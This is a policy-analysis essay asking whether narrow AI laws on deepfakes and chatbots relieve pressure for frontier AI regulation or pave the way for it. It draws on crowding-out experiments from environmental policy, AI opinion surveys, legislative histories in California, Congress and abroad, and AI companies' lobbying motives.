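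Leicht's preferred alternative is for legislators to set safety goals and license private organizations to work out how developers should meet them. This isn't quite frontier regulation in the sense of rules against catastrophic risk, and he considers it more promising for near-term harms than for long-term ones. A legislature could therefore follow his advice, pass a broad law on how AI systems influence their users, and still do nothing about biological weapons.

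### Experiments on small measures and larger ones

The experiments closest to the pressure-valve claim come mostly from environmental policy. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, environmental activists and government officials respond to voluntary programs in which companies promise to limit their own pollution. Relatively modest programs made all three groups, even the activists, less inclined to seek strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

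A voluntary promise differs from a law. A closer match is six experiments from 2019 by behavioral scientists at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham, which compared two government policies on the same problem. The weak policy was a "nudge" that would enroll households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. The strong one was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Some participants could choose only whether to adopt the tax. Others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so they could choose the nudge without giving up the tax. In later experiments, some participants decided on the nudge before they considered the tax.

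| Comparison | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support for the tax with the nudge, or after it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial experiment, 201 people | 70% | 55% |
| Tax described as costly to households | 45% | 26% |
| Tax described as costly, with an unrelated nudge on retirement savings | 44% | 44% |
| Alumni of a public policy school | 76% | 59% |
| Final experiment | 70% | 60% |
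| Final experiment, with a statement that the nudge achieves little | 70% | 72% |

Some comparisons were less clear. In a repeat of the initial experiment with 800 people, support fell by about 8 points whether or not the researchers stressed the cost of the tax, and neither drop was statistically significant. Across all the environmental experiments, the average effect was 0.30 standard deviations, which is modest but large enough to decide a close vote. The effect also appeared among the alumni, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced public policy.

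The retirement result matters most for AI. A small policy reduced support for a large one only when both addressed the same problem. Whether a chatbot law reduces support for a frontier law may therefore depend on whether voters see teenage suicide and engineered viruses as a single AI problem or as two separate problems. The effect also ran in only one direction, since deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

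The effect disappeared when people were told either that the nudge would make little difference to total emissions or that the government could use carbon tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither piece of information reduced support for the nudge itself. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that the sponsor of a chatbot law could say openly that the law does nothing about catastrophic risk without losing votes for it.

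*Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (Werfel, 2017) attributes a similar effect to a feeling that enough progress has been made. Japan had run a national campaign to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident. About four years later, Werfel surveyed some 12,000 Japanese people and gave half of them a checklist to mark which energy-saving actions they had taken. The others received either a description of the campaign with no checklist or no information about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* (Kubota, 2017) reports that people who got the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions.

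A checklist with only one very easy action made no difference. Werfel also gave the checklist to about 200 people who had earlier answered without it, and those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. If AI laws have a similar effect, hearing about one deepfake law might change nothing, while reading that the state has passed a dozen AI laws could make a voter think the problem is being handled. That is a guess, since remembering one's own good deeds may feel quite different from reading about what a legislature has done.

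### Null results and who pays

Other researchers have looked for this effect and not found it. *Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in Iran and Australia. In the first, 303 Iranians and 308 Australian students rated either eight individual actions and two government policies, or two individual actions and eight government policies. In the second, about 620 members of the Australian public rated only individual actions, rated only government policies or took a science quiz. The task people were given made no significant difference to their support for government policy in any of the three samples, or to how responsible they thought the government was.

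These null results don't rule out a small effect. With about 208 people in each group, the second experiment had, by a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 0.27 standard deviations, and it could easily have missed one half that size. The researchers also found that Australians who said they came across more individual solutions in daily life supported climate policy slightly less, although this correlation doesn't show which caused the other.

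*Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019), which pooled many studies, is consistent with the null results. It put the average effect of one green behavior on support for environmental policy at −0.01 standard deviations, or practically nothing. An average near zero can hide effects in particular groups. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* found that, among 1,846 rural landowners in New Zealand, information about the importance of individual action lowered support for climate policy in agriculture. It was less likely to lower support for biodiversity policy, which again suggests that one measure reduces support for another only when both concern the same problem.

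The null results weaken the pressure-valve claim less than they appear to, because most of them concern what individuals do at home, whereas a narrow AI law is a government policy. The carbon tax experiments are the better guide because they compared two government policies, and they found the effect fairly consistently. But there is good reason to expect a smaller effect for AI. A carbon tax costs voters money, so a cheap alternative gives them an excuse to avoid it, while the costs of frontier laws fall mostly on a handful of very large companies.

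Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found that thinking about one's own sustainable behavior rarely reduced support for climate policy, and did so only when the researchers described the costs as falling on individuals instead of industry. Voters have little personal reason to prefer a chatbot law to a frontier law, unless companies persuade them that frontier rules will make AI products worse or more expensive, or make the country lose its lead over China.

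### Evidence about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the reverse claim, that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms such as bias and misinformation. In three experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits, or read no headlines. The headlines about catastrophic risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but this result did not recur in the third.

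*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites this as support for assuming, as a general rule, that claims about one AI worry crowding out another are false. That seems a fair default for worry. But the pressure-valve claim is about relief, which these experiments didn't test because no participant read that a government had solved a problem. A person can worry about both deepfakes and rogue models, and still relax about both when a deepfake law passes.

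Hoes and Gilardi also checked which answers tended to go together and found that catastrophic and immediate risks formed two separate groups, which suggests that people regard them as different problems. If voters think about laws in the same way, a chatbot law would not reduce support for a frontier law, just as the retirement nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax. But voters might distinguish the risks and still just want the government to "do something about AI companies", which a chatbot law could satisfy. Nobody can tell which is true from ratings of risk alone.

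Present harms clearly interest the public more than catastrophic risks do. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought immediate harms were much more likely than catastrophic ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from their own tests of campaign messages, that concern about AI rises when people hear about nearby harms like lost jobs and damage to mental health, and that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. Social Change Lab, which studies protest and public opinion, tried to measure willingness to act in a randomized trial with 3,467 British adults, published in March 2026. On its index, environmental harms from AI scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

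That petition shows how concern about narrow harms might help frontier regulation. Someone who signs it because of a data center's water use has still asked for AI regulation, and a legislator could count the signature as support for a frontier bill. The risk is that a law on water use might be enough to satisfy that person.

Polls find large majorities for both narrow and broad rules. In the United States, 90% of people want children's safety put ahead of the technology sector's growth, and 80% told Gallup in 2025 that they wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, so the two groups must overlap heavily. In Britain, which has had an Online Safety Act since 2023, 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. The Act evidently didn't satisfy all of the demand for regulation, though the figure might have been higher without it.

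These polls are weak evidence of how much pressure the public puts on legislators. Respondents can favor every proposal without giving anything up, and "AI safety" in Gallup's question could refer to a chatbot's effect on a child or to a model that escapes its developer's control. Support for a frontier law could also fall from 80% to 70% without changing any legislator's vote. Legislators are more likely to notice the much smaller number of people who write to them or choose a candidate because of the issue. If narrow laws reduce the pressure for broader ones, they would do so mainly through their effect on those people.

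### An experiment that would test the claim

None of this research measures how the passage of a narrow AI law affects support for a frontier law. An experiment that did so would be fairly simple. Researchers could take a state that had recently passed a chatbot law, where many residents hadn't heard about it, and randomly divide them into four groups:

- one reads something unrelated to AI;
- one reads about a teenager whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself;
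- one reads the same story and learns that the state has passed a law in response;
- one reads the story, learns about the law, and also learns that it does nothing about catastrophic risks.

Everyone would then say whether they supported a specific frontier law, such as one requiring outside audits of the most capable models. They could also send their legislator a message about it, which would measure pressure better than a survey answer. The last group is included because a similar statement removed the effect in the carbon tax experiments. *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support* (Raimi, 2021) recommends presenting small actions as steps toward a higher goal, and the researchers could test that wording in a fifth group.

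Most people who debate the pressure-valve argument don't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the law. Suppose support for the frontier law is 60% among people who read nothing about AI, 68% among those who read only a story about the harm, and 64% among those who read the story and also learned about the chatbot law. Learning about the chatbot law then lowers support by 4 points, but the story and the law together raise it by 4. The right figure is the drop if the story would have been in the news anyway, but the rise if most people heard it only because legislators held hearings on a chatbot bill.

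The experiment would need about 3,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 67%. It would need only about 150 per group to detect a drop of 15 points, like the one in the initial carbon tax experiment. A small study that found no effect could therefore rule out a large drop but not a small one.

A survey also can't show what happens over several years, when interest may fade, as Downs expected, or a new constituency may start to organize. To find out, researchers would need to interview the same people repeatedly, starting before the governor decides whether to sign a bill, both in that state and in similar states with no such bill. Each time, they should ask whether people have heard of the law. If support for frontier rules fell only among those who had, that would be the best evidence yet that narrow laws act as a pressure valve, although people who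 follow the news closely may also differ in other ways.

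## What legislatures did next after passing narrow AI laws

Passing a narrow law could displace frontier regulation in a legislature even if the public still wanted frontier regulation just as much. Committees have time for only so many bills in a session, and the full chamber can debate even fewer. Politicians also want credit for acting. The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members of Congress put much of their effort into things they can personally claim to have achieved. A senator who has passed a deepfake law can already tell voters about having acted on AI, and may gain little from a second law on a subject that voters find harder to picture.

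If narrow laws displace a frontier bill by taking up legislative time, the bill would die waiting for a hearing or a vote despite having enough support. If they displace it by letting politicians take credit for having already acted on AI, legislators would have time for the bill but lose interest, or a governor would veto it and point to the narrow laws.

Some narrow laws take little legislative time. New York passed its first chatbot law inside a budget it had to pass anyway, and the UK added its powers over chatbots to a crime bill already in Parliament. A frontier bill usually needs its own hearings and vote.

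### Who has passed what

The dates below are when a governor or president signed a law or a legislature adopted it, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Place | Narrow laws | Frontier law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Both** | | |
| California | Deepfakes, October 2019 and September 2024; chatbots, October 2025 and September 2026 | SB 1047, vetoed September 2024; SB 53, September 2025; SB 813, September 2026 |
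| New York | Sexual deepfakes, September 2023; chatbots, May 2025 and October 2026 | RAISE Act, December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois | Sexual deepfakes, July 2023; ban on AI therapy, August 2025 | SB 315, July 2026 |
| European Union | Directive covering sexual deepfakes, May 2024; ban on nudification tools, agreed May 2026 | AI Act, June 2024 |
| South Korea | Sexual deepfakes, 2020, strengthened September 2024 | AI Basic Act, December 2024 |
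| **Narrow only** | | |
| US federal government | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | None |
| Washington and Oregon | Chatbots, March 2026 | None |
| United Kingdom | Online Safety Act, October 2023; power to cover more chatbots, April 2026 | Promised July 2024, still delayed |
| Australia | Sexual deepfakes, August 2024; chatbot codes in force March 2026 | Broad AI rules proposed September 2024, dropped December 2025 |
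| **Frontier only** | None of the places examined here | |
| **Neither** | At most four US states, counting only sexual deepfake laws in January 2026 | None |

Every place in the table with a frontier law also has a narrow law. Because almost every place has a narrow law, we would see this pattern whether narrow laws were stepping stones or had no effect. California, New York and Illinois each passed a deepfake law at least two years before a frontier law, so a narrow law doesn't make frontier regulation impossible, but it might still delay or weaken it. California's six-year gap is weak evidence of delay because hardly any legislators were proposing frontier regulation before 2023.

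The three states also share other traits that could explain both kinds of law. Democrats control all three governments, and all three legislatures are full-time or close to it, so they have more staff and time to pass bills of any kind.

### California's veto and what followed

California's legislature passed SB 1047 and a group of deepfake bills in the same 2024 session, so the narrow bills didn't keep SB 1047 from passing. If they displaced it, that happened when Governor Newsom decided which bills to sign. He signed three bills on election deepfakes on September 17 and two on sexual deepfakes on September 19. On September 29 he vetoed SB 1047 and signed two bills against AI-made sexual images of children.

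Newsom's veto message mentioned the proposals legislators had sent him on current risks, including deepfakes. When his office announced the veto, it also publicized the AI bills he had signed. This fits the credit version of the substitute theory well, because Newsom could reject the most prominent AI bill in the country and still present himself as a governor who regulated AI.

But he also gave reasons unrelated to deepfakes. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Large AI companies had lobbied against the bill, and several of California's Democrats in Congress had opposed it. He probably would have vetoed SB 1047 even if the deepfake bills had never reached him.

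The following year, Newsom again had popular narrow bills to sign, but this time he also signed the frontier bill, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. He signed the chatbot bill, SB 243, two weeks later. Having a narrow bill to sign was therefore not enough to make him reject a frontier bill. The most important change was that SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047 had. Because SB 243 was signed after SB 53, it wasn't an established law that SB 53 could build on, although the older deepfake laws might have been.

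Newsom did much the same in September 2026. He signed two bills on AI evaluators and auditors early in the month, as well as 13 children's online safety bills, including SB 1119 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Of the first two, SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029. Neither contains the "kill switch" that SB 1047 would have required.

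California has therefore kept adding to its frontier rules while passing narrow laws, which is strong evidence that a legislature can stay interested in AI after passing one narrow law. It is weaker evidence about how strict the frontier rules would have been without the narrow laws. If legislators had spent less of 2026 on chatbots, they might have tried to bring back the shutdown requirement, or the earlier veto might have deterred them.

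### New York, Illinois and the states with short sessions

New York enacted its first chatbot law on May 9, 2025, and its legislature passed the RAISE Act about five weeks later. Sponsors had introduced RAISE in March, so the chatbot law didn't inspire it, but legislators evidently still had the time and interest to pass it. Governor Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to California's SB 53, and signed it that December. She used much of SB 53's wording, so California's example explains the changes better than the chatbot law does. The state's second chatbot law came after RAISE, in October 2026.

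Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025 and enacted its frontier law, SB 315, eleven months later. It was the last of the three states to pass a frontier law, and its law is the only one of the three that requires yearly outside audits. So legislators who had already acted on a narrow harm were willing to go further than California. But *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first major AI lab to endorse SB 315 and that it was looking for state bills that raised the safety standard. Support from a company that the law would regulate may have mattered more to the bill than the therapy ban did.

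New York and Illinois passed their frontier bills, so neither can be an example of a narrow law displacing one. Legislatures with little time are a better place to look. Washington's 2026 session lasted 60 days and Oregon's only about five weeks. Both states passed chatbot laws and neither passed a frontier law, even though Democrats controlled both governments. In sessions that short, even a few afternoons spent on a chatbot bill could easily use up the time a frontier bill needed. But a complicated frontier law would be hard to pass in five weeks even without a chatbot bill. Showing displacement would require a frontier bill that had the votes, a committee chair who ran out of time for it, and evidence that the chatbot bill took that time.

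### The markup that Cruz put off

The US Senate appears to offer something close to that evidence. According to Stan's summary of a Reuters report, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, cancelled a markup (a meeting where a committee amends bills and votes on them) before the August 2026 recess to focus on child safety legislation. On its own, this looks like a clear case of substitution.

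In *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*, Duball (2026) reported in July that Cruz was considering July 29 for a markup of AI bills but had not officially scheduled one. The markup might also have covered child safety, since Cruz was deciding whether to take up Senator Marsha Blackburn's package, which included KOSA. NAMIC (2026), an insurance trade association, noted that college sports legislation could delay the timetable.

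Franklin Square Tech Weekly's *It's the Final Countdown* describes the postponed meeting as a separate markup of a bipartisan framework for frontier models. It reports that Cruz delayed the markup until after the recess while senators negotiated over mandatory safety testing, government oversight and requirements to reduce risks.

The children's bills were further along, and people were pressing for them. Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026) reported in April that lawmakers were concentrating on the risks of chatbots to children. Legis1, a legislative news site, reports that a parents' rally in May prompted Cruz to promise publicly that his committee would advance the bills. The agenda in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026) listed five children's bills and no frontier bill.

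In *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, Liu (2026) describes parents holding up pictures of children who had died when the committee met on August 5. Besides KOSA, the committee advanced Cruz's CHATBOT Act on parental controls, a bill on chatbots and children's privacy, and one that would order a study of AI toys. A fifth bill, on age checks for pornography sites, won 15 to 13 but needed another vote because too few senators were in the room. Liu also reports that a group of civil rights organizations criticized the package for leaving out enforceable AI rules that protect people of all ages. This is a version of the complaint that harm-specific laws substitute for frontier regulation, although these groups wanted rules on transparency, discrimination and personal data.

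Even if nobody had written the children's bills, the committee probably would not have acted on frontier AI that week. The frontier bill had no public text, and its sponsors had not settled who would test models or what the government could do about a bad result. *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026) reports that on July 30 Senator Amy Klobuchar was still promising that she and John Thune would advance the bill "immediately" after the recess.

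Even so, a delay of a few weeks can matter a great deal late in a Congress. By Duball's count, as of July 21 both chambers would be in session on only 33 more working days that year. If Cruz had held the negotiators to a July deadline, they might have compromised or produced a bill that the committee rejected. Losing that deadline is the most harm the child safety markup could plausibly have done to the frontier bill.

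### How the talks stalled

The frontier bill had a second chance in September. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned of human extinction, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the senators might introduce it the following week. Gold's sources thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described new disputes over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the committee's top Democrat, had raised concerns publicly.

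Republican leaders were not keen. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), John Barrasso, the Senate's second-ranking Republican, said he didn't see a solution that would get a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies could regulate themselves. President Trump called the concern about AI a "hoax". Thune wondered whether his own bill would get any traction "with everything going on right now".

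Floor time was short, but children's bills were a small part of the reason. In the week before the August recess, senators were also trying to pass government funding, sanctions on Russia, rules for cryptocurrency markets and dozens of nominations, according to Franklin Square Tech Weekly. In the House, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News (2026), *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). He did not, and the House left early and would not return until after the November elections (McDaniel (2026), *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*).

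The Commerce Committee also held a markup on September 16, where it advanced Cruz's bill on government officials who pressure companies to suppress speech, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026). If committee time had been the main obstacle to the frontier bill, the committee could have taken it up then. Cruz named a different obstacle when the talks stalled at the end of the month, telling Everett and Gold that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, between the election and the start of the next Congress.

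That session began badly for a bipartisan bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Republican News* (2026) reports that Democrats boycotted a November 18 markup where the committee advanced twelve bills.

Punchbowl, a news outlet that covers Congress, also reported, citing sources, that the negotiators were at one point close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic, a company that the bill would regulate, put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays the report. Anthropic wanted to require companies to disclose risks publicly, and it objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to stop models.

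The voluntary accord on frontier safety that AI executives signed with Trump on September 29 may have been a closer substitute for the frontier bill than any child safety law was. The accord didn't cause the talks to stall, because they already had. But in the carbon tax experiments, a weak measure reduced support for a strong one only when both dealt with the same problem. The accord and the Senate bill both concern the most capable models, so a senator who wants to avoid voting for binding rules can more easily point to the accord than to KOSA.

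### Two objections in two days

Also on September 29, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block by objecting. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). He objected again the next day when Blackburn tried the same shortcut for her NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over deepfakes that imitate their voice or likeness.

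Cruz blocked Blackburn's bill on the Senate floor, although it was popular in both parties and he had voted for it in committee. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), drawing on Politico, reports that he considered the bill unready because it might restrict satire and other protected speech. Senator Chris Coons, a co-sponsor, replied that Congress had no AI bill more ready to pass. Cruz had also just blocked an AI safety bill, so if he had been using narrow laws to relieve pressure for broader ones, he had a good reason to let Blackburn's bill through.

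The two objections are weak evidence that narrow and frontier bills face some of the same opponents, in which case both kinds fail together and neither replaces the other. Objecting is easy for a senator, and a senator who insists on a vote doesn't necessarily oppose the bill. Cruz sponsors the CHATBOT Act and was negotiating the frontier bill, so he doesn't oppose all AI legislation. He may prefer bills that he helped write.

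One detail does favor the substitute theory. Cruz pointed out that his own TAKE IT DOWN Act was the only major AI bill to become law in the current Congress. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) lists no other enacted law as of August 3. This is the kind of credit that Mayhew described, and a senator who can already claim one success may feel less need for another. But he made the remark during a fight over another deepfake bill. If having passed one deepfake law makes Cruz less interested in a second, narrow laws displace each other too.

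Narrow bills also fail in Congress for their own reasons. According to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker*, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act in January 2026. The bill, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, had still not become law in August. Congress has enacted so few AI laws of any kind that its failure to pass a frontier law needs no special explanation.

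### The European Union

The EU adopted its frontier rules a month after a directive that covers sexual deepfakes, and almost two years before it agreed to ban nudification tools. The AI Act of June 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These duties began to apply in August 2025.

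In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to amend the Act. The agreement bans AI tools that make sexual images of real people without consent or sexual images of children. It also delays the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, which had been due to start in August 2026, to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

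The dates don't support the idea that the narrow ban substituted for the general regulation weakened in the same package. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the Grok scandal of January 2026 made nudification an urgent subject. Its main stated reason was that the technical standards companies needed were late, and businesses had been lobbying for relief. The ban may have had the smaller effect of making the package easier for reluctant members of Parliament to accept.

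The high-risk duties also aren't frontier regulation in the sense used here, because they depend on how someone uses a system. A hiring tool can be subject to them however small its model is. The agreement left the duties for the most capable models in place. So the EU case is evidence that politicians can pair a popular ban with a retreat on other rules, but it isn't evidence that a narrow law has weakened rules on catastrophic risk.

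### The United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea

The UK is the best foreign candidate for displacement, because its government promised frontier legislation and then passed only narrow measures. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration. By that summer ministers were discussing a later, more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright, a bitterly disputed issue by then.

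The delay therefore began nearly a year before the Grok scandal and the new powers over chatbots. Those measures couldn't have caused it, but they may have made it easier to prolong, because a minister asked what the government is doing about AI can point to the action against Grok. The measures were part of the Crime and Policing Bill, so they are unlikely to have taken the frontier bill's parliamentary time. But they show how a government can keep responding to AI scandals without ever having to find time for a frontier bill.

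In September 2024, a month after Australia's parliament passed a sexual deepfake law, the government proposed broad mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings and for general-purpose models. The timing suggests that the deepfake law had not satisfied ministers. They dropped the proposal in December 2025 and chose to rely mainly on existing laws and the new AI Safety Institute. By then the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had urged them to pause the safeguards, and they were hoping to attract investment in AI. Those reasons seem sufficient to explain the decision, but Australia also had an active online safety regulator by then, which may have made the case for relying on existing laws more convincing.

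South Korea's legislature, by contrast, passed a broad AI law soon after a narrow one. In September 2024, after a scandal over sexual deepfakes that spread on the messaging app Telegram, it made possessing or watching them a crime. Three months later it passed the AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, although much of the Act promotes the AI industry or regulates particular uses. Legislators had been working on versions of the Act for years before the scandal, so the deepfake law probably didn't lead to it, but didn't prevent it either.

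## Why AI companies support some narrow bills

When OpenAI or Google endorses a child safety bill, people who want frontier regulation often suspect that the company is accepting a cheap rule to avoid an expensive one. That concession pays off for the company if:

Cost of the narrow law < cost of the frontier law × fall in the frontier law's probability

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot law would cost a developer 10 and a frontier law would cost it 200. The developer breaks even if the chatbot law makes the frontier law 5 percentage points less likely. If the chatbot law cuts the chance of a frontier law from 40% to 30%, the developer saves 20 on average and comes out 10 ahead. But if the chatbot law is a stepping stone and raises the chance from 40% to 45%, the developer pays 10 for the chatbot law and its expected frontier costs rise by another 10, so it has good reason to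 oppose even a cheap chatbot law.

The argument also depends on the frontier law being expensive. SB 53 mostly requires large developers to publish and follow the kind of policies they already had. If a law like that cost 20 instead of 200, supporting the chatbot law would be worthwhile only if it made the frontier law 50 percentage points less likely to pass. So the argument is much stronger for a law like the vetoed SB 1047 than for the frontier laws that states have passed.

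Developers can also lobby to weaken the frontier bill. San Francisco Public Press reported that legislators removed strong provisions on liability and transparency from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act amid intense lobbying by AI companies. In the example, the frontier law has a 40% chance of passing, so halving its cost saves 40 on average, four times the net gain from the concession.

### Other reasons to endorse a bill

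A company that expects a narrow bill to pass anyway may prefer to help write it. *The Chatbot Moment* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early in 2026, and by June eleven states had passed chatbot laws (Eichen and Leong, *Chatbot laws*, 2026). Suppose a chatbot bill has a 90% chance of passing whatever a developer does, and the developer can cut its own cost from 16 to 10 by supporting the bill. Its support then saves it 5.4 on average, even if the law has no effect on frontier regulation.

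For AI companies, lawsuits may be worse than regulation. A statute can specify what a company must do and limit who may sue, while a jury can award a very large sum for conduct that no statute clearly prohibited.

A company may also support a rule that would burden its rivals more. If it already has a crisis protocol, for example, it loses little when the state requires one. Tom Pickett, who runs the mental health company Headspace, told Axios he hoped California's first chatbot law, SB 243, would "raise the bar on others" that lack the right protocols (*California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025).

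Companies also care about their reputations, and some of the people who run them presumably want to stop chatbots from encouraging children to kill themselves. Sincere support for a bill is hard to distinguish from support with other motives, but there is no reason to rule it out.

Any of these motives can lead a company to endorse a bill, so an endorsement shows only that the company prefers the bill to the alternatives it expects. It doesn't show what effect the law will have. Even a company that endorsed a chatbot law purely to stop a frontier law could be wrong that it would do so, because its lobbyists have no better experimental evidence than anyone else.

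### The campaign against AB 1064

Companies fought California's AB 1064 hard in 2025, which suggests that narrow laws are not always cheap for them. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes steady opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists also opposed the bill.

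In an alert to legislators, the trade group CCIA (2025) compared AB 1064 to a California law on violent video games that the Supreme Court struck down for violating minors' free-speech rights. CCIA's Aodhan Downey told Lima-Strong that subjective standards, such as the rule against putting validation ahead of accuracy, would lead to many lawsuits. Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, another trade group, argued that nearly every AI tool would fit the bill's definition of a companion chatbot. In September, CCIA and its allies acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still asked Governor Newsom to veto it.

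The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, campaigned publicly against AB 1064. In *Don't Let AB 1064 Stifle Innovation in Tech*, it warned that California would lose teaching tools such as chatbots that notice when a student is frustrated and adjust the lesson. Lima-Strong found that the coalition had spent more than $50,000 on over 90 digital ads about California politics in three months, with over two dozen of them opposing AB 1064. TechNet spent about $10,000 on ads against the bill.

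After the veto, Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Lima-Strong found much less spending. In the first half of 2025, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported nearly $200,000 of California lobbying, CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network reported $40,000, and these sums covered many bills. But they leave out the busiest months and spending by individual companies, so the total may have been much higher.

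The opposition to AB 1064 fits the calculation. The bill might have forced developers to exclude everyone under 18. If that cost a developer 100, the bill would be worth accepting only if it made a frontier law 50 percentage points less likely. That is impossible for a law with a 40% chance of passing.

Several of the same groups first opposed SB 243, the weaker chatbot bill, but came to support it after legislators made major concessions. According to a Senate analysis quoted by Daily Journal, amendments had narrowed the bill's requirements, exempted some products, removed outside audits and delayed enforcement. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's pediatricians then withdrew their support. The pediatricians warned that the bill could mislead parents into believing their children were protected. TechNet still had concerns about SB 243, and the American Innovators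 Network asked Newsom to veto both bills.

This is good evidence that companies will support a weak narrow bill as an alternative to a strong one. But both bills were about children and chatbots, so it doesn't by itself show that companies supported SB 243 to avoid a law on weapons or loss of control. That claim is even harder to support because Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier bill, before SB 243.

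The concession didn't protect the companies for long either. In 2026 TechNet argued against SB 1119, the stricter successor to SB 243, partly by saying SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it worked. It also complained that SB 1119 brought back the audits that legislators had removed from SB 243 after "industry engagement", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. As the substitute theory predicts, TechNet used an existing narrow law as a reason not to pass another, but the Assembly passed SB 1119 anyway.

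### The rival ballot measures

Common Sense Media responded to the AB 1064 veto by proposing a measure for California's November 2026 ballot. In December 2025 OpenAI proposed a competing measure that largely copied SB 243, which was already law. Under the terms of each, only the measure with more votes would take effect if voters approved both. Critics told CalMatters that OpenAI's proposal was manipulative and designed to block stronger protections.

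On January 9, 2026, the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) described the merged measure as its own text, with OpenAI's full support. It would have required companies to:

- estimate users' ages and apply protective settings to minors;
- prevent chatbots from simulating romance with children or making them emotionally dependent;
- offer parental controls, and alert parents if a child showed signs of self-harm;
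- assess risks to children every year and submit to independent audits;
- stop targeting ads at children.

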